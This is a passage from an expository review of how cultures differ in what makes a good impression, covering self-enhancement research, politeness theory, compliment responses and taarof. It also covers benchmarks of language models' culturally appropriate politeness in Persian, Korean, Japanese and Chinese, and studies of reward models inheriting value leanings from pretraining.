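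If Japanese people really are unusually conscientious, comparing themselves with their neighbours could hide it, but could hardly put their self-ratings near the bottom of the world. To rank that low, they would also have to hold themselves to a stricter standard than their neighbours meet, or describe themselves modestly. Some researchers doubt the reference group effect itself. The preprint *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* calls it "alleged" and re-examines its premise with two large international surveys.

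### Seeming capable and seeming proper

Paulhus distinguishes two kinds of socially desirable responding, which make modesty on questionnaires easier to understand. One is self-deceptive enhancement, as when someone is sure that his first impressions are always right. The other is impression management, which is probably what someone is doing when he claims never to have told a lie.

*What Is the Relation Between Cultural Orientation and Socially Desirable Responding?* (Lalwani, Shavitt and Johnson, 2006) compares two kinds of socially desirable responding across cultures. Americans scored higher than Singaporeans on self-deceptive enhancement but lower on impression management, and European Americans differed from Asian Americans in the same way. Which group appears to give more flattering answers therefore depends on the questions asked.

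The United States and Singapore differ in many ways besides individualism, so three further studies measured each participant's outlook. Horizontal individualism, which means wanting to be distinct and self-reliant without wanting to outrank anyone, correlated with self-deceptive enhancement but not with impression management. Horizontal collectivism, which means stressing common goals among equals, showed the opposite pattern.

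Lalwani, Shrum and Chiu (2009) found the same split and linked it to people's goals. Individualists tended to focus on pursuing gains and hopes (a promotion focus), which accounted for their inflated view of their abilities. Collectivists tended to focus on avoiding mistakes and meeting obligations (a prevention focus), which accounted for their concern with looking proper.

A person who really does follow the rules will also score high on impression management, so some of what looks like misreporting by collectivists may be honest. Even so, the pattern fits a distinction that psychologists use for social judgement, between agency (getting things done for oneself) and communion (getting on with others). Both groups care how they come across, but individualists flatter themselves mostly on agency and collectivists mostly on communion.

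### Whether everyone needs to feel good about themselves

*Is There a Universal Need for Positive Self-Regard?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 1999) reviewed anthropological, sociological and psychological research and found little evidence that Japanese people need a positive view of themselves. They more typically focused on their own shortcomings. This challenged psychologists' long-held assumption that everybody wants a positive self-view. For someone whose main aim is to meet others' expectations, knowing their own faults is more useful than feeling confident.

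Constantine Sedikides and colleagues replied in 2003 that people everywhere flatter themselves on the traits their own culture values. In their study, Americans rated themselves above their peers mostly on individualist traits such as independence, while Japanese participants did so mostly on collectivist traits such as loyalty. On this account, a Japanese employee may play down her talent but still be sure she is more considerate than her colleagues.

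The two sides then disagreed about which experiments count. In 2007, Sedikides, Gaertner and Vevea sorted the published effects into those they considered valid, relevant tests and those they did not. A reply from Heine's side, *Which studies test whether self-enhancement is pancultural?* (2007), pointed out that 27 of the 29 accepted effects came from a single method, in which people compare themselves with a typical peer. All 24 rejected effects came from other methods. This is a serious objection because people tend to rate almost any particular individual above the average of a group, so rating themselves above average doesn't necessarily show self-regard.

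In a review that also supports the universalists, Sedikides and colleagues (2015) concluded that implicit self-esteem is similarly high across cultures. Researchers measure it indirectly, for instance by how quickly people pair words about themselves with pleasant words. If the measure works, Japanese people may feel about as good about themselves as Americans do but admit it less.

Japanese modesty may reflect what people believe about themselves, or it may be closer to manners, like the rules for answering a compliment. On either account, openly praising one's own abilities is less usual in Japan than in the United States, so the dispute matters less than it seems to for what makes a good impression. Neither side has shown that Japanese people dislike being thought well of.

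### Excitement and calm as ideals

Self-ratings are a roundabout way of finding out what people admire. Research on emotions gets closer, because it asks people what they would like to feel. Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006), in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, proposed affect valuation theory, which has three parts:

- The emotions people would like to feel, their ideal affect, differ from the emotions they do feel.
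- Culture shapes the ideal more than the actual feelings, and temperament shapes the actual feelings more than the ideal.
- People's ideals influence what they do, including how they judge others.

Their questionnaire lists states such as excited, happy, calm and sad. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how much they actually feel each one in a typical week, then how much they would ideally like to. In one of the two studies, European Americans valued excitement more and calm less than Hong Kong Chinese did. Chinese Americans valued excitement as much as European Americans did, and valued calm more than either other group. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how excited or calm they actually felt.

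The proposed explanation is that people value the emotions that help them reach their goals. Excitement helps people who want to influence others, because they have to act, while calm helps people who want to fit in, because they have to hold back and pay attention. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) tested this idea in one survey and three experiments, and concluded that these goals account for differences in ideal affect both between Americans and Chinese and within each group.

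These ideals also affect impressions of other people. In a later chapter, Tsai (2013) reports that the more people value excitement, the friendlier they find people with excited rather than calm expressions, and the better they think of doctors who recommend an energetic way of life. The same broad grin could seem warm to one person and excessive to another.

Nearly two decades later, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, pooled the individual answers of 31,034 people from 124 datasets. Some groups use the ends of a rating scale more than others do, so the researchers rescaled each answer against that person's other answers:

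rescaled answer = (rating − the person's average rating) / the person's standard deviation

A positive number means that the person wants that feeling more than most of the others on the list. The averages below also adjust for how much people actually felt each emotion:

| Ideal emotions | European Americans | East Asian Americans | East Asians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, peaceful, relaxed | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
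| Excited, enthusiastic, elated | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Dull, sleepy, sluggish | −0.83 | −0.82 | −0.62 |
| Hostile, nervous, fearful | −0.89 | −0.88 | −0.81 |

The 2006 result held for excitement but not for calm. European Americans still valued excitement more than East Asians did, by 0.32 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen European American would value excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But European Americans now also valued calm slightly more, by 0.15 standard deviations. This reversal came from other teams' data. In datasets from Tsai's own team, the two groups did not differ on calm.

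Tsai and colleagues think European Americans want calm more than they used to. Their ratings rose slowly, by 0.009 points a year on the five-point scale, or about 0.2 points over the two decades of data. The test of whether the three groups had changed differently narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). All three groups wanted calm more than excitement, so the popular summary that Americans want excitement and East Asians want calm is out of date. Of the feelings in the table, the groups differed most on feeling dull and sluggish, which East Asians minded less.

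### Whether outgoing people do better among outgoing people

If a culture admires extraversion, outgoing people there might be expected to feel better about themselves. Fulmer, Gelfand and colleagues, in *On “Feeling Right” in Cultural Contexts* (2010), tested a version of this idea which they call the person-culture match hypothesis. They used data from more than 7,000 people in 28 societies and a type of statistical model that lets the benefit of a trait vary from one society to another. In outline it looks like this:

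well-being = a + (b + c × society's average trait level) × person's own trait level

Fulmer and colleagues found that extraversion was more strongly linked to well-being and self-esteem in more extraverted societies. As a hypothetical example, one extra point of extraversion might go with 0.3 points more well-being in an average society, and with 0.5 points more in a society whose average extraversion is a point higher. They found the same pattern for promotion focus and for a taste for getting on with things.

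The study measured how people felt about themselves, not what others thought of them, so it doesn't show that people reward extraversion more where it is common. It also could not show that matching one's culture causes the benefit. *On the Inner Workings of the Person–Culture Match Effect on Well-Being* (2026) reports the first experiments on that causal question, with 1,251 people in total. Matching one's own culture raised well-being, but only among people who considered their culture central to who they are.

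The 56-nation data allow a rough check. Schmitt and colleagues also measured self-esteem, and calculated how strongly it went with each trait among individuals in ten regions:

| Region | Extraversion and self-esteem | Neuroticism and self-esteem |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.37 | −0.51 |
| South America | 0.14 | −0.21 |
| Western Europe | 0.43 | −0.51 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.39 | −0.42 |
| Southern Europe | 0.34 | −0.44 |
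| Middle East | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| Africa | 0.27 | −0.28 |
| Oceania | 0.42 | −0.51 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 0.32 | −0.41 |
| East Asia | 0.28 | −0.45 |

The extraversion column fits the hypothesis only loosely. East Asia and South America had low extraversion scores, and the link between extraversion and self-esteem is weaker there than in Western Europe, as Fulmer and colleagues would predict. But the link is also weak in the Middle East and Africa, which did not stand out as introverted.

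### Extraversion and emotional stability compared

The preference for calm people seems to depend less on culture than the preference for outgoing ones, even though neuroticism scores varied more between nations (5%) than extraversion scores did (3%). How much of a trait people report is a poor guide to how much they admire it. East Asians reported the most neuroticism of any region, but those who reported more of it also thought less of themselves. This link was almost as strong as in North America, so the high scores evidently don't mean that worrying makes a good impression in East Asia.

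In nine of the ten regions, self-esteem correlated more strongly with emotional stability than with extraversion. The correlation with extraversion was about a quarter weaker in East Asia than in North America, and the correlation with emotional stability was about an eighth weaker. This only modestly supports treating the traits differently, because the two correlations varied by similar amounts across all ten regions. Both were weakest in South America and the Middle East, where the questionnaires may have worked less well. Emotional stability is also measured partly with neuroticism items about feeling depressed, which overlap with low self-esteem and so account for part of the correlation.

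The emotion data separate the traits more clearly. All three groups in the 2025 review put hostile, nervous and fearful feelings at or very near the bottom of what they wanted to feel. The groups differed only slightly over calm, and the direction of the difference had changed since 2006. They differed more, and more consistently, over excitement, the emotion closest to outgoing behaviour. This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the appeal of emotional stability depends less on culture than the appeal of extraversion does. A direct test would have people in many countries judge strangers who differ in only one trait, and none of these studies did that.

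### What people share and where they differ

Cultures agree on much of what makes a good impression, and hardly anyone's idea of one includes being anxious or hostile. Across the 31,034 people in the 2025 review, the average ideal rating on the five-point scale was 4.2 for feeling happy, 4.0 for calm and 3.5 for excitement, against about 1.5 for sadness and for hostile or nervous feelings. In every region that Schmitt and colleagues studied, outgoing people and emotionally stable people had higher self-esteem than others.

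People differ more over how much excitement is attractive, whether to claim talent openly, and whether it is better to look capable or proper. These are differences of degree, and grouping people by nation captures them only crudely. In the 56-nation study, Indonesia's Big Five profile was closer to the United Kingdom's than to any other country's, and Finland's was close to Israel's. Mexicans differed from one another about 1.6 times as much as Malaysians did. Older people also valued excitement less in the emotion data, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale for a 40-year difference in age.

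East Asians are especially far from sharing a single taste. South Koreans valued excitement 0.85 standard deviations more than Japanese people did, more than twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians as a whole. On the rescaled measure, South Koreans averaged 0.64, close to the European American figure of 0.68, while Japanese people averaged 0.28.

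## Politeness rules for praise, modesty and directness

Someone who wants to seem warm or modest has to put it into words, and every language has rules about how to praise people, how to answer praise and how bluntly to ask or disagree. In the most influential account of these rules, *Universals in language usage* (1978), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson compared three unrelated languages (English, Tamil and the Mayan language Tzeltal) and found close parallels in how their speakers word polite remarks. They reissued the essay as a book, *Politeness*, in 1987.

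### Face and the weight of a request

Brown and Levinson traced the parallels to face, the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. They divided it into positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face, the wish to be left alone to do as one likes. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, and a request threatens their negative face because it asks for time or effort.

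Speakers can soften the threat with positive politeness, which shows friendliness through things like praise, jokes and first names. They can also use negative politeness, which shows restraint through things like apologies, hedges, titles and an easy way to say no. Other options are to hint, keep quiet or be blunt. An assistant that opens with "Great work!" is using positive politeness.

The heavier the threat, the more softening it needs. Brown and Levinson express the weight as a sum:

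W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition their culture considers the act to be. Suppose an employee wants someone to check a report this evening. If we score each factor from 1 to 10, R might be 3. For a close colleague, D and P are both 1, so the total, W, is 5. She could say, "Could you look this over tonight? You're so good at spotting mistakes." For a director she barely knows, D might be 4 and P 5, so W is 12. She then needs something like "I'm sorry to trouble you when you're so busy, but I wondered whether you might have time to look at this."

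These numbers are invented, and social distance has no standard measure. But the formula shows how a universal theory can allow for cultural differences. In the theory, people everywhere add up the same three things, but the values they give them vary by culture.

The formula can also give the same score to two requests that would sound quite different in Korean or Japanese. Borrowing a friend's car for the weekend might score 1 + 1 + 8, and borrowing the director's pen 4 + 5 + 1. Both total 10, so both should need the same amount of politeness. But the friend would hear casual verb forms and perhaps a lot of apologies, while the director would hear respectful verb forms even in a request for a pen.

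### Politeness as knowing one's place

Critics from East Asia based their arguments on this kind of mismatch. In 1988, Yoshiko Matsumoto argued that Japanese speakers care less about guarding their own freedom than about acknowledging their position relative to others. People meeting for the first time say *doozo yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, roughly "please treat me well". Taken literally, this is a request, so it ought to threaten the stranger's negative face, but in Japan it is polite because the speaker admits to depending on the other person.

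In 1989, Sachiko Ide distinguished volition, where a speaker picks a strategy to get something done, from discernment (*wakimae* in Japanese), where a speaker uses the form the situation requires. A Japanese student who mentions that a professor has read a book should use a respectful verb for "read", even though the remark asks nothing of anyone and so poses no threat to soften.

Yueguo Gu made a related case for Chinese in 1990. Jia (2026) explains in *Evaluations of Chinese compliment responses* that Gu proposed four maxims: self-denigration, address, tact and generosity. Under the first, speakers should lower themselves, and not doing so is impolite. Gu also argued that a Chinese host who keeps pressing a reluctant guest to stay for dinner is being polite, though Brown and Levinson's account treats this as intruding on the guest's freedom.

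In *Politeness in the 1990s*, a review of the dispute, Lim reports that most objections concerned the claim that face is universal. Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato defended the theory in 2004, replying that the formula can handle Japanese honorifics (respectful word forms). When the hearer is a superior, D and P are so high that W stays high even if the speaker asks for nothing. In the example of the director's pen, 9 of the 10 points came from the relationship. This is a good answer for remarks made *to* a superior, but it is less convincing for the student, who should use the respectful verb even when the professor is out of the room and only classmates are listening.

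*On the universality of face* tested the theory by comparing how native speakers of Chinese and American English answer compliments, and found that the two groups shared some general dimensions of politeness but used different strategies. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, thinks part of the disagreement is about the word "politeness", which some scholars use in its everyday sense and others as a technical term.

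An assistant needs different information for each kind of politeness. Strategic politeness depends partly on what the speaker is about to ask or criticise, which is usually clear from the conversation, while discernment depends on who the two parties are, even in small talk.

### How Chinese speakers answer compliments

Responses to compliments make a good test case because the rule to agree with the other person conflicts with the rule to be modest. In 1993, Rong Chen asked students in the United States and in the Chinese city of Xi'an to write down how they would respond to various compliments. The Americans accepted 39.3% of the time and the Chinese 1.0%.

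Chen and Yang (2010), in *Responding to compliments in Chinese*, repeated the study with a younger generation in Xi'an and found that most now accepted. Jia collected these results along with later ones:

| Speakers and method | Accept | Deflect | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an, written answers (1993) | 1.0% | 3.4% | 95.7% |
| Xi'an, written answers (2010) | 62.6% | 28.3% | 9.1% |
| Shanghai, natural conversation (2012) | 37.2% | 40.3% | 22.5% |
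| Beijing, natural conversation between two people (2021) | 43.5% | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| Beijing, natural conversation with a third person present (2021) | 17.6% | 41.6% | 28.0% |

The years are publication years, and the Beijing rows leave out some less common kinds of answer. The 1993 study counted explanations, such as saying where one bought the dress, as rejections, while the 2010 study counted them as deflections. Without explanations, the 1993 rejection rate falls to 76.9%. The rise in acceptance is far too big for this difference in counting to explain.

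Chen and Yang attribute the change to Western influence in Xi'an since the early 1990s. This is plausible, but comparing two groups of students years apart can't separate Western influence from everything else that changed in China. He (2012), in *Different generations, different face*, also notes that Chen and Yang recorded what people said they would do, not what they did. In the natural conversations, people accepted compliments less often than the Xi'an students said they would, and least of all in front of a third person. The old rule now seems to apply mainly in more public settings.

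In 2019, Jia had 512 English majors at Chinese universities each read about a student named Xiaohong who accepted, deflected or rejected a compliment. On a scale from 1 to 5, accepting scored 3.43 for appropriateness, deflecting 2.92 and rejecting 2.81. Accepting also left the best impression, although readers found it slightly more conceited than rejecting. One reader called Xiaohong's deflection "a bit pretentious". Readers responded well when she accepted praise for a new dress, but when she accepted an American student's praise for her English, they found it no more appropriate than the alternatives and clearly more conceited.

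Jia chose English majors because they have had a lot of contact with Western values, so the results probably overstate how much the country as a whole has changed. Even so, a model that learned from older textbooks that Chinese people reject compliments would give many young people out-of-date advice.

### Taarof, or politely insisting

Iran has an especially elaborate system of ritual politeness called taarof, in which people make offers they may not mean, refuse things they want and play down praise. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying, even though in many other countries it would be polite to say thank you and get out.

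Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, built a test of 450 role-play scenarios around taarof. They identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural references. Each scenario specified a place, roles for the user and the model, some background, an opening remark and the response Iranians would expect. GPT-4 generated some scenarios by varying the surface details of others. Five native Persian speakers with backgrounds in language technology, linguistics and social science then reviewed all the scenarios.

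Taarof was the right response in 70% of the scenarios and out of place in the rest. For example, if an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting for everyone to try, the chief executive would offend by declining it. Without such cases, a model could score well by refusing everything. GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the expected response, and agreed with human labels on 94% of the 50 replies researchers checked.

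They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who have family ties to the language) and 11 non-Iranians.

| Who answered | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

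GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 tuned on Persian text, did about as well at taarof as non-Iranians. The models did best on gifts, perhaps because many cultures expect people to refuse a gift at first, and worst on requests and compliments. Some non-Iranians badly misunderstood taarof. When a host offering chocolate said "I won't take no for an answer", one replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

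All of those model scores came from English prompts. When prompted in Persian, GPT-4o gained 33 percentage points on the scenarios that called for taarof, DeepSeek V3 gained 32 (from 36.6% to 68.6%), Claude 3.5 Haiku 25, Llama 3 13 and Dorna 11. The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof that they did not apply in English, even though the English prompts set the scene in Iran. Deleting the mention of Iran left their scores almost unchanged but lowered Llama 3's by about 12 points.

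### Polite by general measures and still wrong

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that classifies text by politeness. It rated 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations. At least 42.8% of all replies were therefore rated polite or somewhat polite but didn't meet those expectations. Typical failures were accepting an offer straight away, asking directly for help, and answering a compliment with thanks and a mention of how hard one had practised.

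This is the study's most important result about whose standard models follow. A rater who knows nothing of taarof would probably approve of those replies. A reward model trained on that rater's choices would score them highly, and the preference data would not show the error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the same gap between surface politeness and cultural fit and attributes it to training mostly on English text, which favours directness.

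Some of the models' correct replies relied on gender stereotypes. GPT-4o was right 43.6% of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar gap. The models often justified an offer to pay or carry something by saying that men should do so, but in these scenarios the rules of taarof are the same for everyone.

Training helped a lot. The researchers held back 105 scenarios and taught Llama 3 on the others:

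| Llama 3 8B | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| After training on example answers | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| After direct preference optimisation | 79.5% | 70.4% |

Putting 12 examples in the prompt raised the score on scenarios that called for taarof to 57.6%, so much of the gain from example answers was available without training. Preference training brought the model close to native speakers. The right-hand column also rose, from 63.0% to 70.4%, which suggests the model had not simply learned to refuse everything. But that column covers only 27 scenarios, and the rise amounts to two more correct answers. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training pairs and judged the results, which may have inflated the trained models' scores.

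The models in this study played passengers, guests and employees, so the results show whether a model can apply the politeness rules for people, not how an assistant comes across when it speaks as itself. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### Honorifics and modesty in newer models

Korean verb endings mark the relationship between speaker and hearer, so a speaker can't avoid the question of rank. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six speech styles. Four depend on the social positions of the two people, and the other two are for informal talk between people who are fairly close.

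Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoCar*, tested 11 models as in-car assistants on the three most common styles. *Hapsyo* is formal and suits safety alerts and first meetings. *Haeyo* is polite but friendly, and many assistants use it by default. *Hae* is for close friends and family. The researchers told the model which style to use, and a reply passed only if every sentence was in that style. Some of the scores were:

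| Model | Hapsyo | Haeyo | Hae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 81% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 83% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64% | 43% | 97% |
| EXAONE 4.0.1 32B (LG, South Korea) | 77% | 34% | 82% |
| HCX-007 (Naver, South Korea) | 24% | 22% | 75% |

Most failures came from mixing up the two polite styles, so few of these replies would have sounded rude, but they would have seemed to keep switching between chatty and ceremonious. Models from Korean companies did no better, although some of them are fairly small.

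Models were also poor at spotting the mistakes. Their unaided judgments of speech style matched human labels 69% of the time. Agreement rose to 94% when the researchers added a simple check of verb endings. A developer who relies on a model to rate Korean answers could therefore reward the wrong style without noticing.

According to *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), language models often reduce Korean's speech levels to a single formal one. *NormGenesis* (2025) gives an example of mixed speech levels in a generated dialogue, where a man who is late to meet his friends apologises with a polite ending and then continues in casual speech.

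The evidence on Japanese is more encouraging but more limited. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) examined how GPT-4.5 translated emails from an American employee to a Japanese supervisor. With every prompt, the model dropped most pronouns and put requests in a respectful passive form that makes them less imposing. With a plain prompt, it kept first names and only added *-san* or *-sama*. When the prompt specified what was wanted, the model also added self-deprecation that was not in the English, which suggests it could apply the modesty rule but did so mainly when told to.

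For Chinese, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRiL*, gave 12 models 2,196 short scenes and asked them to analyse each scene and write the next reply. In one, a data analyst has worked late to help a supervisor, who promises to buy dinner some time. The offer may just be politeness. A good reply accepts the thanks warmly without holding the supervisor to the dinner or solemnly declining it.

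The models averaged 68 out of 100 for analysis and 27 for replies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the reply task had nearly twice as many possible deductions for each point available, but some failures were real. In another scene, a former roommate asks whether quitting a job at 30 to study abroad is worth it, and says the question is about a friend. GPT-5.1 scored 100 for its analysis, which noted that he probably meant himself, but 0 for its reply, which teased him about it and so took away his cover. On a sample of 110 scenes, four Chinese adults wrote poorer analyses than most of the models but better replies than all except two.

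### One reply under two sets of rules

Suppose a user sends an assistant a grant application and asks whether it is ready. It reads well, but the budget items add up to $400 less than the stated total. A reply built on positive politeness might be:

> Great work! This is clear and persuasive. Just fix the budget, which comes to $400 less than your total, and send it off.

One built on deference and modesty might be:

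> Thank you for letting me read your application. I may have misunderstood something, but the budget seems to come to $400 less than the total. Would you perhaps be able to check it before you send it?

Both replies contain the same correction. The cheerful reply protects the user's positive face with praise and then gives an order. The deferential reply lowers the speaker and turns the order into a question. It leaves out the praise because telling people their work is good implies a right to grade it, which can be presumptuous from someone of lower standing.

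A reader used to cheerful directness may find the deferential reply evasive, while a reader used to deference may find the cheerful one patronising. Self-deprecation works between people because both know it is a ritual, so "I may have misunderstood" and "seems" are good manners from a junior colleague. But when a machine that does make mistakes uses the same words, a reader could take them as a real warning about its arithmetic.

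### Rules for a speaker without rank, age or kin

Many politeness rules depend on facts about the speaker that an assistant doesn't have. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) explains that Bangla has three words for "you": *apni* for elders, authority figures and strangers, *tumi* for peers, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. The choice depends on age, role and closeness, but an assistant isn't anyone's elder or sibling.

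Shop assistants and receptionists speak respectfully to customers both older and younger than themselves because the job requires it. An assistant model has a similar role and can follow the same rule, which would mean using *apni* in Bangla and *haeyo* or *hapsyo* in Korean. This is a sensible default, but service manners tend to be formal, and many people now use assistants more like a friend or a tutor. It is still unclear from the service role whether an assistant should reply in casual Korean to a user who writes in it.

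The assistant often doesn't know the user's own position either, especially when drafting a message for the user to send to someone else. In *PragAlign*, Zhong and Hachisuka (2026) built a system that marks such facts as unknown and asks one question if the answer could change the reply. Nine Chinese speakers ranked its replies first in 51% of their judgements, against 16% for replies written without this step. Three Japanese speakers showed no clear preference, but that is too few people to conclude anything.

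Politeness rules about trading favours carry over least well to assistants. An Iranian guest refuses tea at first to spare the host trouble, and a passenger insists on paying because the driver has earned the fare. An assistant doesn't drink tea or have money, and writing another draft doesn't use up its free time. In Brown and Levinson's formula, R, which measures how much a request imposes, is close to zero for almost anything a user asks of it.

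An assistant's requests and criticisms can still threaten the user's face, so the politeness rules that protect it still apply. The assistant must also interpret what the user says. If it offers to rewrite a letter and an Iranian user answers "no, please don't trouble yourself", the user may be declining or may be waiting for a second offer. Repeating the offer would be polite if the user is waiting for it, but pestering if the user meant no. None of these studies asked users in Iran, Korea, Japan or China which response they would want from a machine.

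## What pretraining contributes

Pretraining text is the earliest possible source of an assistant's habits of praise and deference. It can shape the finished assistant's manner in two ways. First, tuning multiplies the odds the starting model gives a phrase, so phrases that web text made likely have a head start. Second, developers make the reward model from a language model that has also been through pretraining, and raters' choices adjust that model without first erasing what it learned there.

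A small extension of the earlier formula shows what the second route could do. Suppose the reward model gives warm replies a bonus that comes from its own pretraining and not from the raters:

new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^β × exp(β × bonus)

In the earlier example, 73% of raters preferred the warm reply. The starting model wrote it 10% of the time, and tuning with β = 3 raised that to 69%. A half-point bonus would raise it to 91% instead, and a half-point penalty would raise it to only 33%.

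### Ten reward models and the greatest thing ever

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such bonuses in ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. In earlier work, the same group had used reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

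In the 2026 study, researchers asked the question in 54 ways, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary each time would have taken a lot of computing, so they scored only words from two dictionaries psychologists had compiled. One covers agency ("success", "skills") and communion ("love", "friends"), and the other moral ideas such as care and authority.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave communion words high scores would have ranked them near the top both times. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium effect with plenty of overlap between the two groups.

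Llama leans towards agency only in comparison with Gemma. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama reward models still had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. Gemma reward models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

The moral dictionary gave less clear results. Care words passed the reversal test, with Gemma ranking them higher as the best thing and lower as the worst. Authority words failed because Llama reward models ranked them higher for both questions, which looks more like a tendency to rank certain words highly than a value.

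Model size is unlikely to explain the split between Gemma and Llama. Three of the four Gemma reward models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama ones had more than 8 billion, but the next two experiments found the same split in small models of similar size.

### The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama

To find where the difference began, Christian and colleagues compared how likely the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, were to answer with each of 82 agency and communion nouns. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained showed the same split as the reward models. The split therefore existed before either company trained its model to be an assistant.

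They also solved the tuning formula for the reward:

reward = (1/β) × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant

Any two models define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first into the second, and the algebra holds even if the second wasn't trained from the first. This reward is the same log ratio used to explain how Olmo 3 learned to cave from the contrast between two Qwen models.

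The raw ratio has a practical flaw. A junk token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama would score 13.8, while a real answer that went from 20% to 40% would score only 0.7. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by how often the models would actually give the answer. With p for Gemma's probability and q for Llama's:

score = ½ × (p + q) × ln(q / p)

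The real answer now scores 0.21, and the junk token scores almost nothing. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten authority words, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the weighted score recovered all ten.

The score ranked 85,517 tokens as candidates for the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" came first, at 0.50, and "Love" came second to last, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark for bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

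The gap mostly grew with model size, which Christian and colleagues take as a sign that the effect is robust. But the growth may partly come from the scoring method. The score gives more weight to likely answers, so two models that each put most of their probability on one word will show a larger gap than two that spread it over many words. The ranking also includes words that aren't clearly values, such as "Friend", which was sixth from the top on Llama's side.

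### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

The reward models on public rankings differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 2 2B and kept the preference data and training settings identical. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing before it closed. As it narrowed, Gemma's reward model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and Llama's did the same for communion words such as "families".

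More data helped, while switching to a different dataset made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring Llama and Gemma close together. Two other results make that figure look less reassuring:

- A reward model made from Qwen2.5 3B, by the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's. Its gap with the other two was still open after about 100,000 pairs.
- A pair of Llama and Gemma reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team had used a method that deliberately preserves the original model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings.

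In these experiments, the researchers trained only a small set of weights added to the models, a common way to save computing. Full training might erase more of what the reward models inherited. The researchers also started from instruction-tuned versions, so that inheritance includes whatever Meta, Google and Alibaba had already taught them.

The study establishes less about whose standard assistants follow than its title might suggest. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, so a difference between them can't be explained by a contrast between American taste and someone else's. Three models that differ in training text, size and tuning are also far too few to support ranking the families from individualist to communal, with Llama at one end and the Chinese model at the other, as psychologists would expect. The questions were also all in English.

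One-word answers are also very different from conversation. An assistant that names love as the greatest thing ever might still be curt about a user's essay. There is some evidence that the pattern extends to answers of several tokens, but not to whole replies. Christian and colleagues think that preference training deals effectively with "style, tone, and avoidance of harmful content", and that values persist from pretraining. If they are right, an assistant's manner may be one of the things pretraining controls least.

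### How much of the text is in English

Most developers keep the make-up of their pretraining text secret. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having base models generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting the languages that came out. The first row below shows Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers start from, and the other rows are estimates for individual models:

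| | English | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Sarashina2.2 (Japan) | 73.7% | 2.0% | 21.3% | 0.4% |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japan) | 63.4% | 0.1% | 36.4% | 0.0% |

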